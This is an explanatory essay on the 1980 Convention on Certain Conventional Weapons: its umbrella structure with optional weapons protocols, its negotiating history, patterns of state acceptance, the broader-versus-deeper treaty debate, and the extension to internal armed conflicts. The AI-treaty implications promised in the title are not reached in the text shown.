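# The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: an umbrella treaty with separate weapons protocols, and what it implies for a treaty on frontier AI

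## What the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is and why it became an umbrella

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty on weapons that, in the words of its full title, "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". It is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The treaty's main text has eleven articles and bans no weapons. The bans and restrictions are in five separate protocols annexed to it, each covering one class of weapon and binding only the states that accept it. When the White House submitted the treaty to the US Senate, the State Department described the main text as "merely" a framework of procedural and formal provisions (*Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, 1994).

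The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists 128 parties (states bound by the Convention) in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, by the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026), gives the same count for the parties' conference in November 2026. Four more states (Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam) signed in 1981 or 1982 but have never ratified.

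| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | 1980 | 1983 |
| II | Mines, booby-traps and other devices | 1980 | 1983 |
| Amended II | Stricter revision of Protocol II | 1996 | 1998 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | 1983 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 1995 | 1998 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | 2006 |

Amended Protocol II has its own row because a state must accept it separately from the 1980 original. Protocol V deals with explosive remnants of war, which are munitions left unexploded or abandoned after fighting. According to UNODA's summary, it covers clearing them, recording where they are likely to lie and helping the people they injure. The other protocols are mostly use restrictions, which limit how, or against whom, a state may use a weapon. Protocols I and IV forbid any use of the weapons they cover, but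 even they do not stop a state from making and keeping those weapons.

### The two principles behind it

The two tests in the title, excessive injury and indiscriminate effect, are more than a century older than the treaty. In *Convention of 10 October 1980 on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*, a short history for the UN's online law library, Sandoz (2010) found both in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of states gave up small explosive projectiles. According to the Declaration's preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and disabling as many soldiers as possible is enough to achieve that. A weapon that pointlessly worsens the suffering of someone already disabled, or makes death inevitable, therefore goes beyond the aim and has no justification.

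Humanitarian law now has two rules of this kind. The first protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The second protects civilians by allowing attacks only on combatants and military targets, so it counts against any weapon that strikes civilians and military targets alike. A bomb filled with glass breaks the first rule because glass fragments disable a soldier just as steel ones would, but a surgeon cannot find them. An unmarked minefield on farmland breaks the second. In the United Nations text of 1980, the Convention's preamble restates both principles. The preamble also includes the older Martens clause, under which people caught up in war keep the protection of custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

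These principles seldom settle arguments about particular weapons. Sandoz described how a group of doctors tried to define "superfluous injury" by measurable criteria, such as permanent disability, near-certain death in the field and very high mortality in hospital. States have never endorsed the criteria internationally, and no recognised authority exists to apply them, so a government that wants to keep a new weapon can deny that it violates the principles. States have therefore had to name weapons one at a time, as they did with expanding bullets in 1899, poison in 1907 and gas in 1925. Any treaty of this sort ends up as a list, and its drafters must decide how to combine the items in one agreement.

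The word "conventional" reflects an earlier dispute over nuclear weapons. When states rewrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949, they left out most of the rules on how armies may fight, because the United States would not risk a ban on using nuclear weapons and several other states refused to discuss lesser weapons unless nuclear weapons were included. States broke the deadlock years later by sending nuclear, chemical and biological arms to separate disarmament talks, which left humanitarian lawyers free to work on everything else.

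### What makes a treaty an umbrella

An umbrella convention is a parent treaty that contains general and procedural rules, with the substantive rules in separate protocols. Under Article 4 of the CCW, a protocol becomes an integral part of the Convention only for the states that accept it, though a state must accept at least two protocols to join.

Most of the eleven articles serve this arrangement. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, regardless of the other protocols. Only the states bound by a protocol can adopt amendments to it. A party can leave a single protocol by giving a year's notice. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol on a kind of conventional weapon that existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, asks the parties for their views. If a majority, numbering at least eighteen,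 agrees, the Secretary-General must call a conference and invite every state, party or not.

An umbrella treaty lets each state choose among its protocols, unlike a single treaty with annexes binding on all, though the two can look similar on paper. Suppose the negotiators of 1980 had put their rules on fragments, mines and incendiaries into three such annexes. A state that could not accept the rules on incendiaries would have had to stay out, or try to join with a reservation, a formal statement excluding or changing a rule for itself. Under the umbrella, the same state can join and accept only the protocols on fragments and mines. If its neighbour has accepted only those on fragments and incendiaries, then only the protocol on fragments binds them to each other. The drawback of this design is that there is no weapon on which all 128 parties to the Convention have accepted the same rules.

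### How the weapons question reached the negotiating table

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has drafted much of this law, made the first attempt at such rules after the Second World War. *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Mathews, 2001) describes the draft that the ICRC put to a Red Cross conference in New Delhi in 1957. It would have banned weapons whose harmful effects could spread unpredictably or escape their users' control, including incendiary agents, radioactive agents and landmines. Too few governments were interested to turn the draft into a treaty.

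The war in Vietnam changed that. In *Weapons and the Law of Warfare*, Peterson (1980) recalled that international concern at the start of the 1970s had centred on the weapons the United States used there. According to Mathews, the well-publicised use of tear gas and herbicides prompted some of this concern, which also covered napalm, anti-personnel mines, small-calibre bullets and fragmentation weapons, including cluster bombs. Incendiary weapons, including napalm, received particular attention at the United Nations from 1970 to 1975, according to its *Napalm and other incendiary weapons*.

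In *Certain Conventional Weapons Convention*, Roach, a US Navy lawyer who sat on the American delegation, traced the formal effort to a 1968 human rights conference in Tehran. The conference asked for a UN study of whether the law of war needed new treaties on methods and means of warfare. The study, which followed in 1969, suggested examining the legality of napalm. Sweden and Mexico were the most active governments. Roach doubted that the motives were purely humanitarian, since the subject could hardly be separated from national security and opinions about Vietnam. His remark is partisan but fair, because the weapons under discussion were largely those that one side was using in a war still going on.

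Governments first tried to deal with these weapons as part of a broader negotiation on protecting war victims. From 1974 to 1977, a diplomatic conference in Geneva negotiated two Additional Protocols to the 1949 Geneva Conventions. These are unrelated to the CCW's own protocols. At its first session, the conference set up a committee on conventional weapons. Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia gave the committee a paper proposing prohibitions and restrictions on incendiaries, anti-personnel fragmentation weapons, anti-personnel mines, small-calibre bullets and flechettes, which are small metal darts released in large numbers.

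The ICRC held two meetings of government experts to support the committee, at Lucerne in the autumn of 1974 and at Lugano in early 1976. At both, some experts argued for total bans on specific weapons, while others thought these were out of reach and wanted to concentrate on restricting use. The ICRC sided with the second group. At the end of the Lugano meeting, the ICRC's vice-president, Jean Pictet, said he preferred modest results that everyone could accept to projects that "look dazzling on paper" and achieve nothing. He warned that such projects would probably weaken humanitarian law as a whole.

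Mathews divided the states into two camps. Sweden, Norway, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, along with developing states such as Egypt and Mexico, considered high-technology anti-personnel weapons particularly inhumane and wanted them prohibited. The major military states, including the United States and the larger NATO members as well as the Soviet Union and its larger allies, either opposed limits on such weapons or argued that the subject belonged in a disarmament forum. Mathews noticed that the first camp assumed more advanced weapons were also crueller. This assumption appealed to some developing states and guerrilla movements, which were unlikely to own the advanced weapons.

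By its last session the conference still had not agreed on which weapons to cover, or on whether to protect soldiers as well as civilians. It adopted general principles in the Additional Protocols but named no weapons, and recommended that governments hold a separate conference on the subject. The UN General Assembly took up the recommendation in December 1977 and asked for agreements that would weigh "humanitarian and military considerations" together.

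### Why the negotiators settled on an umbrella

A preparatory conference met in Geneva in 1978 and 1979. Its report (United Nations, 1979) records who proposed what, which makes it fairly easy to see which ideas were likely to succeed.

| Weapon | States behind the main draft or paper, 1978–79 | Outcome in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-detectable fragments | 40, including the United States and the Soviet Union | Protocol I |
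| Mines and similar devices | 11, mostly Western | Protocol II |
| Incendiary weapons | 13, mostly neutral and developing, with several rival drafts | Protocol III |
| Small-calibre bullets | 3 (Mexico, Sweden, Zaire) | A resolution |
| Fuel-air explosives | 3 (Mexico, Sweden, Switzerland) | Nothing |
| Anti-personnel fragmentation weapons | Mexico alone | Nothing |
| Flechettes | Mexico alone | Nothing |

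Mexico also submitted a preliminary outline of a general treaty on conventional weapons. The full UN conference opened on 10 September 1979 and set up a working group on a general treaty, chaired by the Mexican diplomat Antonio de Icaza. According to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980), the group's task was to draft a convention to which "optional protocols or clauses" on particular weapons would be attached. The 1979 session ran out of time. Delegates had begun work on the parent text only at the conference itself, had much left to do on incendiaries, and still disagreed on a few points about mines. A second session, from 15 September to 10 October 1980, completed the work. Eighty-five states took part in at least one of the sessions.

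According to Mathews, delegates chose an umbrella treaty because they could by then see there would be "agreement on only a limited number of weapon types". They took decisions by consensus, so a majority could not vote to include a weapon that the major powers wanted to keep. A parent treaty with separate protocols let them adopt the few agreements they had reached and add more later. The final report supports the point about later additions. It records that the conference had found no time for fuel-air explosives, fragmentation weapons and flechettes, and that many delegations felt these could be taken up later through the Convention's review procedure. For the states that had wanted bans, the possibility of future protocols was partial compensation.

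Roach wrote that the United States entered the talks as "a holding action", used the first session mainly to find out what others wanted, and devoted the second to making sure that there would be no further multilateral negotiations on restricting conventional weapons. The conference nevertheless produced an open-ended treaty. Everyone may have accepted this structure partly because it gave the reformers another chance and committed the military powers only to the protocols they chose.

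It is hard to prove how far anyone intended this. Roach noted that the real bargaining took place in private conversations and in working groups that kept no minutes, and Mathews was writing two decades later, with the help of recollections from Australian officials and a former prime minister. The documents do show that the wide disagreement over weapons came before the optional design.

### Protocol I, the easiest agreement

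The protocol on non-detectable fragments shows what kind of rule states could agree on. It is a one-sentence ban on using any weapon whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. Thirty-two states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, sponsored the draft at the first preparatory session in 1978. By May 1979 the Soviet Union and seven other communist governments had also sponsored it, bringing the total to forty, a remarkable number from both blocs during the Cold War.

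The State Department told the Senate that the negotiators of Protocol I had in mind fragments of glass or light plastic, which surgeons could struggle to find and which served no legitimate military purpose. The United States had no such weapons and no interest in acquiring them, and as far as the department knew, the same was true of every other Western military. Plastic casings and components remained lawful as long as they were not designed to be the main means of wounding. The department concluded that the protocol was desirable in principle and "in no way constrains U.S. military options".

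Sandoz also rated Protocol I as of minor importance, because armies make little use of such projectiles, but credited it with identifying a clear case of superfluous injury. Both judgements seem right. The protocol settled one application of an old principle, but no army had to give anything up. It has since become the most widely accepted of the protocols, with 121 parties.

Protocol II also required little change from the Western powers. White House papers described it as essentially a Western proposal that on the whole codified practices American and other Western forces already followed. Protocol III did restrict them, because it forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiaries on military targets inside a concentration of civilians. It was the only one of the three protocols that the State Department advised the President to hold back for further study.

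### What the proponents wanted and did not get

The states that had pushed for the treaty saw the outcome as a major disappointment. They felt, Mathews reported, that military considerations had counted for much more than humanitarian ones. Their losses were these:

- They had sought a ban on a range of fragmentation weapons, and got one on fragments invisible to X-rays.
- They had wanted to abolish anti-personnel mines and booby-traps completely. Protocol II instead contains very detailed regulations on using them.
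- On incendiary weapons, again, they had asked for a complete ban. Protocol III protects civilians from these weapons and leaves soldiers exposed to them.
- Fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and ignite it, are missing from the treaty altogether. So are small-calibre bullets, on which the conference passed a resolution in 1979.

The State Department, on the opposing side of the same negotiation, gave a closely matching account. It recalled "determined attempts" at broad prohibitions that the United States and other Western countries found clearly unacceptable, including one on high-velocity small-calibre ammunition of the kind used in the M-16, the standard American rifle.

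The parent treaty was disappointing as well. It applied only to wars between states and to certain wars of national liberation, and a proposal for a committee of experts to look into compliance failed. Parties had to include the Convention in their programmes of military instruction, but they had no duty to write its rules into field manuals or to punish individuals who broke them. Mathews pointed out that Additional Protocol I, which states had agreed only three years before the 1980 Convention, contained duties of both kinds.

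### A clever structure or a neglected treaty

Some observers were pleased at first. The Christian Science Monitor's *Firebombs part of new arms ban* reported from Geneva that diplomats had achieved the first ban on conventional weapons in more than fifty years. Thirty years later, Sandoz called the structure "intelligent" because the law has to keep adapting to new weapons. As evidence that it worked, Sandoz noted that the parties had since revised the Convention and one of its protocols and added two new protocols.

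Adding these protocols was an achievement, and it would have been harder under a treaty with a closed list of weapons. But the additions did not come from the 1980 waiting list. Fuel-air explosives, flechettes and small-calibre bullets still have no protocol, and anti-personnel fragmentation weapons have one only in the sense that Protocol V covers the unexploded bomblets that cluster bombs leave behind. The open structure has helped states address problems that became urgent later, but it has done very little about the weapons that the major powers declined to discuss at the outset.

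The Convention's record in the 1980s gave little support to the favourable reading. It entered into force on 2 December 1983, and then interest in it nearly stopped. Mathews called it "a neglected treaty" in that decade, one that many developing countries thought not worth ratifying and that several major military states did not want to be bound by. By the late 1980s many people regarded it as a failed attempt to combine humanitarian law with arms control. *The Conventional Weapons Convention* (1990), a tenth-anniversary article in the ICRC's journal, was more favourable. Its subtitle was "A modest but useful treaty", though it also observed that serious students of the law of war rarely have grandiose expectations.

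Mathews counted 29 parties at the end of 1991. The UN's register of ratifications, *Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation de l'emploi de certaines armes classiques*, gives the same total, or 31 counting Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which no longer exist. Twenty of the 29 had joined by the end of 1983, and the other nine joined over the next eight years, none of them in 1990 or 1991.

Several major military powers did ratify in the 1980s, including the Soviet Union and China in 1982, India in 1984 and France in 1988. The main absentees were the United States and the United Kingdom, which did not ratify until 1995. Egypt and Sudan, two of the seven states that had put forward the 1974 paper, signed on the first possible day, 10 April 1981, but did not ratify.

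Meanwhile, armies and armed groups laid enormous numbers of anti-personnel mines, and the Convention was ineffective against them. Few states had accepted Protocol II, a significant part of the international community did not respect it, it did not apply to civil wars, and it had no mechanism for monitoring compliance. Mines had also become cheaper and easier to obtain. Mathews attributed the Convention's ineffectiveness to these problems rather than to any basic fault in the protocol's text.

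## Choosing which protocols to accept

Article 4(3) of the 1980 Convention lets each state choose which protocols to accept, but it must accept at least two when it deposits its ratification with the Secretary-General. Sandoz thought it obvious that there had to be some minimum, since the main text makes little sense alone, but did not explain why the number is two. The rule has become weaker as protocols have been added, although its wording has not changed. In 1980 a state could refuse one protocol out of three. There are now five, counting the two versions of the mines protocol as one, and the later ones count towards the minimum, so a state joining today can refuse three.

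### From joining to leaving

Under Article 4(4), a party can add another protocol at any time, without anyone's permission, by notifying the Secretary-General. The Convention's general articles then cover that protocol too, under Article 4(5). The United Kingdom added Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, in this way. The government presented the protocol to Parliament in November 2023, according to *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023), and notified its acceptance in May 2024, more than twenty years after states had adopted the text.

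Under Article 5, the Convention took effect six months after its twentieth ratification, which Poland supplied on 2 June 1983. Each protocol also needs twenty acceptances of its own, but the first twenty states had all accepted all three protocols, so these took effect on the same day as the Convention. A state that accepts a protocol already in force is bound six months after it notifies the UN. The UN received Britain's notification on 13 May 2024, and the UNODA's *Nineteenth Conference of the High Contracting Parties to Protocol V* (2025) gives 13 November 2024 as the date it took effect.

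Under Article 9, a party can leave a single protocol or the whole Convention, and leaving the Convention means leaving all its protocols. The party must give a year's notice. If it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war or occupation ends and the people protected by humanitarian law have been finally released, repatriated or resettled. A government therefore cannot drop a rule in the middle of a war because the rule has become inconvenient. Leaving also does not cancel obligations the state incurred in a conflict before it left.

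Article 9, which covers withdrawal, has a gap. Article 4(3) requires a state to accept at least two protocols when it joins, but no later article requires it to keep two. As worded, the treaty would let a state join with two protocols and withdraw from one a few years later.

### Three states and an outsider

Three invented states illustrate the effect of these choices in a war. Arland has accepted the protocols on fragments (I), incendiaries (III) and blinding lasers (IV). Belmark has accepted those on fragments and incendiaries. Corvia has accepted those on blinding lasers and explosive remnants (V).

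| Pair | Protocols that apply between them |
|---|---|
| Arland and Belmark | I and III |
| Arland and Corvia | IV |
| Belmark and Corvia | None |

Belmark and Corvia are both full parties to the Convention, but none of its weapons rules apply between them. They still have their other obligations to each other under humanitarian law, because Article 2 preserves them.

Now suppose Arland fights the other two at once. It must not drop incendiary bombs on Belmark's troops inside a town or use blinding lasers on Corvia's soldiers. But the Convention does not forbid it to use the lasers on Belmark's soldiers or drop the bombs on Corvia's troops inside a town. A real army would probably apply the rules it has accepted to everyone, since it trains its pilots and gunners only once and allied troops mix on the battlefield. That would be a policy, though, and a government under pressure can change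 a policy much faster than it can leave a protocol.

A fourth state, Dunmore, which never joined the Convention, then enters the war on Belmark's side. Under some older treaties, this would have released Arland and Belmark from their obligations to each other. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, for instance, stopped applying to everyone as soon as a state outside it joined the fighting. Under Article 7(1) of the Convention, however, Arland and Belmark remain bound towards each other by Protocols I and III, whichever other states join the war.

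Arland at first owes Dunmore nothing under the Convention. Dunmore can change this under Article 7(2) by accepting and applying a protocol and notifying the Secretary-General, who must immediately tell the parties concerned. If Dunmore does so for Protocol III, Arland must observe that protocol towards Dunmore as well. The article sets no six-month wait, so Dunmore could gain this protection during the war. But Dunmore could not use Article 7(2) to bind Arland to Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, because Arland has never accepted that protocol.

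Article 7(4) has a similar procedure for movements fighting certain wars of national liberation. An authority representing such a movement can undertake to apply the Convention and its protocols, and the rules then bind both sides equally. According to the United Nations register of declarations, Israel, Türkiye and Singapore excluded the whole paragraph, while the United States excluded the part covering states outside Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United Kingdom said it would consider itself bound only if it had expressly recognised the authority as genuine. States have thus used reservations to choose which parts of the Convention itself to accept, a choice Article 4 does not give them.

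### The third status

A party can either accept or decline an ordinary protocol, but Protocol II, on mines, has two versions in force, from 1980 and 1996. States amended it in 1996, and under Article 8 an amendment takes effect in the same way as a new protocol and does not cancel the older text.

A state joining the convention can accept the amended mines protocol without first accepting the original, according to the ICRC's guide for governments, *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*. A party that has stayed with the original protocol has duties on mines, but it has not accepted the later ban on anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find.

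It is less clear which rules apply between a state that accepted only the 1980 text and one that accepted only the 1996 text. Read literally, Article 7 gives them no common rules on mines. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that joins after an amendment has taken effect also counts as a party to the old version in its dealings with states that never accepted the amendment, unless it expresses a different intention. Choosing only the amended protocol, in a treaty where states choose each protocol expressly, arguably does express a different intention.

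Mathews worried about this sort of complication in 2001, when governments were discussing how to monitor compliance. Putting the procedures into each protocol would have meant amending a protocol that had already been amended. Mathews argued that general rules belonged in the parent treaty, partly to help small defence ministries, which must work out their obligations, often from a text that is not in their national language.

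### Who has accepted what

UNODA gives these totals as of 18 March 2025:

| Instrument | Parties | Convention parties outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | 128 | – |
| Protocol I (fragments) | 121 | 7 |
| Protocol II (mines, 1980) | 96 | 32 |
| Amended Protocol II (mines, 1996) | 107 | 21 |
| Protocol III (incendiaries) | 117 | 11 |
| Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | 111 | 17 |
| Protocol V (explosive remnants) | 99 | 29 |

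Most parties have accepted most of the rules, so their obligations differ less than the treaty's design allows. In the United Nations register, 90 of the 128 parties have accepted all three original protocols, 28 have accepted two and eight have accepted one. Cameroon and the Dominican Republic have accepted none of the three, and qualify as parties through later protocols. Some of the apparent gaps are harmless, since at least eleven states must have accepted the amended mines protocol without the original. The remaining gaps matter mainly because of which states have them.

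The United States is the best-documented case of gradual acceptance. It signed on 8 April 1982, two days before the signature period closed, and announced that it might use its Article 4(3) option when it ratified. It ratified on 24 March 1995 with Protocols I and II, the minimum number, and left out Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, which the State Department wanted to study further. It added Amended Protocol II in 1999. On 21 January 2009, almost 27 years after signing, it accepted the remaining protocols, III, IV and V, along with the 2001 amendment extending the Convention to civil wars. It reserved the right to carry out some attacks that Protocol III forbids.

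France followed a shorter version of the same path. It ratified in 1988 with two protocols and accepted the one on incendiaries in 2002.

Israel joined two days before the United States, also with Protocols I and II, but has never accepted Protocol III. Israel, Japan and Türkiye are all missing from the United Nations register for Protocol V, which covers explosive remnants of war. Russia, China and India accepted that protocol between 2005 and 2010. Türkiye has also accepted only one of the original three protocols.

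Mexico's absence from Protocol V is more surprising, because Mexico was one of the two most active governments in the campaign for new weapons rules around 1970. It shows that states that resisted the treaty are not the only ones reluctant to accept a protocol.

### What the choice buys

The case for optional acceptance is that it brings in states that would refuse a complete package, although it leaves parties with uneven obligations. After joining, a state attends the meetings, teaches its soldiers the rules it has accepted and can accept others when its policy changes. The American record fits this account well. If the United States had been offered a package including Protocol III in 1995, it would have had to stay out or join with a reservation, which would have exposed it to immediate objections from other parties.

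The list of members also supports the argument. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the Convention. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* (last reviewed in 2017) noted that China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States had accepted Amended Protocol II, which limits how mines are used, but had refused to join the Ottawa Treaty, a separate 1997 agreement that bans anti-personnel mines completely. These six countries were most of the world's major current or past mine producers.

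But letting states choose protocols is not enough to attract members. States had the same freedom under Article 4 throughout the 1980s, when hardly any joined. By Mathews's count, membership then rose from 29 at the end of 1991 to 56 at the end of 1995 and 85 by mid-2001. The rule had not changed, but concern about mines had grown, and a conference to revise the treaty was approaching.

The Ottawa Treaty suggests that states don't need a choice of protocols to join a weapons treaty. It offers no such choice and demands much more than the Convention, yet it had 117 parties by June 2001, less than four years after its adoption. The Convention had 85 parties after two decades, and only 59 states had accepted Amended Protocol II.

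Sixty-seven UN members, including Iran, North Korea, Syria and Ethiopia, still have not joined the Convention. Any of them could join by accepting only the two protocols it finds least burdensome, so the burden of the rules is probably not the main obstacle for many of them. They may see little value in joining, as many developing countries did in the 1980s. Optional acceptance seems to have mattered most for a fairly small group of military powers that objected to one particular protocol.

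### Must a broader treaty be shallower?

Political scientists make a general version of this argument. They call a treaty broad if it has many members and deep if it requires members to change their behaviour substantially. The usual view is that broadening a treaty makes it shallower, because each reluctant state that joins lowers the common standard. The usual advice is to start with a small group of committed states and admit others later.

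Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced that trade-off to a hidden assumption that every member must have the same limit. In an earlier model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, eleven states are ranked from least to most by how much pollution each would like to allow, and the members vote on one limit for all. If every state joins, the limit is the one preferred by the sixth, which is the middle state. If only the five cleanest join, it is the one preferred by the third, which is much stricter.

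Gilligan built a model without this requirement. Each state *i* chooses its own level of pollution, *x*, and has a level it would ideally choose for itself, *z*. It would like all the others to emit nothing. Its welfare is

U_i = −(x_i − z_i)² − Σ x_j²

where the sum runs over all other states. The first term is the cost of moving away from its own ideal, and the second is the harm done by everybody else. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. It gives every other state just enough to make signing worthwhile, or more if that state would otherwise cheat. Members punish cheating by going back to their old policies for a time.

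In one of Gilligan's numerical examples, four states would ideally emit 1 unit of pollution each and a fifth, the reluctant state, would ideally emit 2, so total pollution without a treaty is 6. The table compares a treaty that includes the reluctant state with one that leaves it out.

| | All five join | Reluctant state left out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Each of the other three | 0.11 | 0.333 |
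| Reluctant state | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total pollution | 2.182 | 3.465 |

The broader treaty sets stricter limits for every state except the proposer, whose limit rises slightly. The reluctant state gets a lenient limit, but any cut it makes benefits the others, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts in return. Letting the clean states pollute more would not help win over the reluctant state, which wants a loose limit for itself and strict limits for the others.

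On this reasoning, the Convention should be able to gain members without weakening its obligations, because members do not all need to accept the same ones. If Belmark refuses the laser protocol, Arland does not have to accept a weaker one. The design avoids the trade-off between wide membership and strong obligations, at least between protocols.

Within a protocol, the assumption of one standard applies again. Every state that accepts Protocol III accepts the same text, apart from reservations, with no lighter version for a state with a large air force. If the drafters want that state to join, they have to weaken the text for everyone. The protocols also have no real equivalent of Gilligan's lenient limit. In his model, the reluctant state still cuts its pollution by about a third, whereas a state that declines a protocol gives up nothing on that weapon.

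Two further differences limit the comparison. In Gilligan's model, cleaner water benefits everyone, including states outside the treaty. Under Article 7, a party owes restraint only to others that have accepted the protocol or agree to apply it. Gilligan expected the result to hold for treaties whose benefits members can withhold from outsiders, but did not model them. The model also assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state agrees, so an invited state cannot stay out and still enjoy the benefits. This assumption matters in the example because the reluctant state would be better off if the other four made a treaty without it.

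Empirical work also complicates the usual view. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied a large set of agreements and argued that the idea of a dilemma is too simple and probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argued that the trade-off exists in the first trade agreement among a group of states but not in follow-up agreements.

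Strictness alone does not predict which of the Convention's protocols states accept. Amended Protocol II is stricter than the 1980 original and has eleven more parties. Protocol III, which restricts what air forces may do, has only four fewer parties than Protocol I, which required no army to give anything up. These comparisons are rough, because states have had longer to accept the older protocols, and those joining since 1998 have had little reason to choose the superseded text on mines.

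### Concessions without ratification

Sandoz described a weakness that Gilligan's model leaves out. Delegates adopt protocols by consensus, hoping that governments that agree to a text will later accept it. Some states demanded major concessions in exchange for joining the consensus, got them, and then failed to ratify the weakened text.

In Gilligan's model, a state cannot win a concession and then stay out, because it receives the concession in the same bargain that binds it. Under the Convention, a government can influence a protocol's wording at the conference and decide years later whether to accept it, so the others may make concessions to a state that never joins. Optional acceptance makes this easier, since a government can decline the protocol it helped to weaken and still remain a party to the Convention. A state can also refuse to ratify a single all-or-nothing treaty, but then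 it is not a party at all.

Sandoz did not name the states, so the charge is hard to check against the registers. The compromise on incendiary weapons comes close to the pattern. The United States joined the consensus on it in 1980 but stayed outside the protocol for 28 years. It eventually accepted the protocol, so the hope behind consensus had some basis, but until then the other parties had a compromise that one of the main governments they had made it for had not accepted.

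## The extension to internal armed conflicts

In the 1980s a state could accept every protocol and still have no duties under the Convention in a civil war. Article 1 limited the whole treaty to the situations in Article 2 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 (occupations and wars between states) and the wars of national liberation described in Additional Protocol I of 1977, in which a people fights colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime. It left out internal armed conflicts, which are wars within one country between the government and an armed group, or between armed groups. A government that had accepted Protocol III could drop napalm on a rebel-held town without breaking the Convention, although other humanitarian law might forbid the attack.

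### The sovereignty argument

In *Filling the Gaps in the Conventional Weapons Convention*, published a month before the conference that changed Article 1, Matheson writes that governments had long thought wars between states more dangerous than civil wars. Many also insisted that fighting inside their own borders was not the international community's concern.

Kaye and Solomon (2002), in *The Second Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, traced a more specific legal worry behind this to the negotiation of the Geneva Conventions in 1949. Governments feared that applying treaty law to a civil war, even to a very limited extent, would interfere with their lawful suppression of a revolt or give the rebels the status of belligerents. A captured fighter with that status becomes a prisoner of war, and no court may try him for killing enemy soldiers in accordance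 with the laws of war. The government can prosecute a rebel who lacks it for murder.

In 1949, negotiators put a few basic rules for internal wars into Article 3, which is called common Article 3 because it is the same in all four Geneva Conventions. Its last paragraph provides that applying these rules does not change anyone's legal status. In the 1970s, Norway proposed dropping the distinction between internal and international wars, because victims suffer the same way in both. Other governments would not go that far. Additional Protocol II of 1977, a separate treaty on internal wars, applies only if the rebels control territory, among other conditions.

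The limit in Article 1 excluded most of the wars in which the weapons the Convention regulated were killing people. Mathews reported that, in the early 1990s, anti-personnel mines were estimated to kill or severely injure up to 27,000 people a year, most of them civilians. Matheson named the civil wars in Angola and Mozambique, where fighters routinely used these mines to kill large numbers of civilians. The third example was Afghanistan, where the war was international but the Soviet Union treated it as internal. Because the Convention did not cover internal conflicts, a government had a reason to classify a war as internal.

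### Mines first

Delegates first extended only the mines protocol to internal armed conflicts. At the First Review Conference (1995–1996), the United States and others wanted the revised protocol to cover internal wars. China, India and Pakistan at first opposed this, according to Matheson, arguing that it would intrude on their sovereignty or put their forces at a disadvantage against insurgents who ignored the new restrictions. They eventually had to acknowledge that a stricter protocol would be largely meaningless if it did not apply to the wars that most threatened civilians. In return, they obtained clauses confirming that the protocol gave outsiders no grounds to intervene and insurgents no international recognition.

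The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records a different account from India's delegate, who recalled that India had proposed in 1996 to extend the entire Convention but had failed to get consensus. Both accounts could be true if India changed its position during the conference, which lasted more than seven months.

Amended Protocol II therefore has its own article on scope, which covers internal wars, while the protocols on fragments, incendiaries and blinding lasers kept the old limit. A state that had accepted all four protocols was bound only by the mine rules when it fought rebels. Matheson found it "bizarre and unjustifiable" to protect civilians from incendiaries in wars between states but not in civil wars.

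Extending the rules on mines to internal conflicts made it easier to extend the rest of the Convention. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court and a 1999 protocol on cultural property in wartime both covered internal conflicts. The ICRC lawyer Maresca (2002) reported in *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that no party to the Convention opposed the extension by the time the conference met in December 2001. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, told the delegates in a message that internal conflicts were "now claiming many more casualties than wars between states" (quoted by the Acronym Institute).

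### A new protocol or a new Article 1

The remaining disagreement was about method. During preparations for the conference, the ICRC proposed an additional protocol to extend the scope of the whole Convention. The United States proposed amending Article 1.

According to Kaye and Solomon, who were American diplomats, the ICRC's representatives were cautious about amending the Convention because they saw this as a "re-opening" that could put other provisions at risk. They also noted that there was little precedent in humanitarian law for simply amending the main body of a treaty.

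However, a protocol on scope would have fitted the Convention badly. Article 8 provides for new protocols on further "categories of conventional weapons", and this one would not have dealt with any weapon. Unless its drafters provided otherwise, it would also have counted towards the two-protocol minimum for joining, so a government could have joined by accepting it and only one protocol on weapons.

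The protocols on fragments, incendiaries and lasers all took their scope from Article 1, so amending that article would change all three at once. To repeat what had been done for mines, delegates would have had to amend each protocol separately, and each amendment would have needed twenty acceptances. Argentina wanted the principle written into the Convention itself so that it would apply to every existing and future protocol. Poland, Mexico, New Zealand and Brazil also said they preferred an amendment, and the European Union submitted wording for one.

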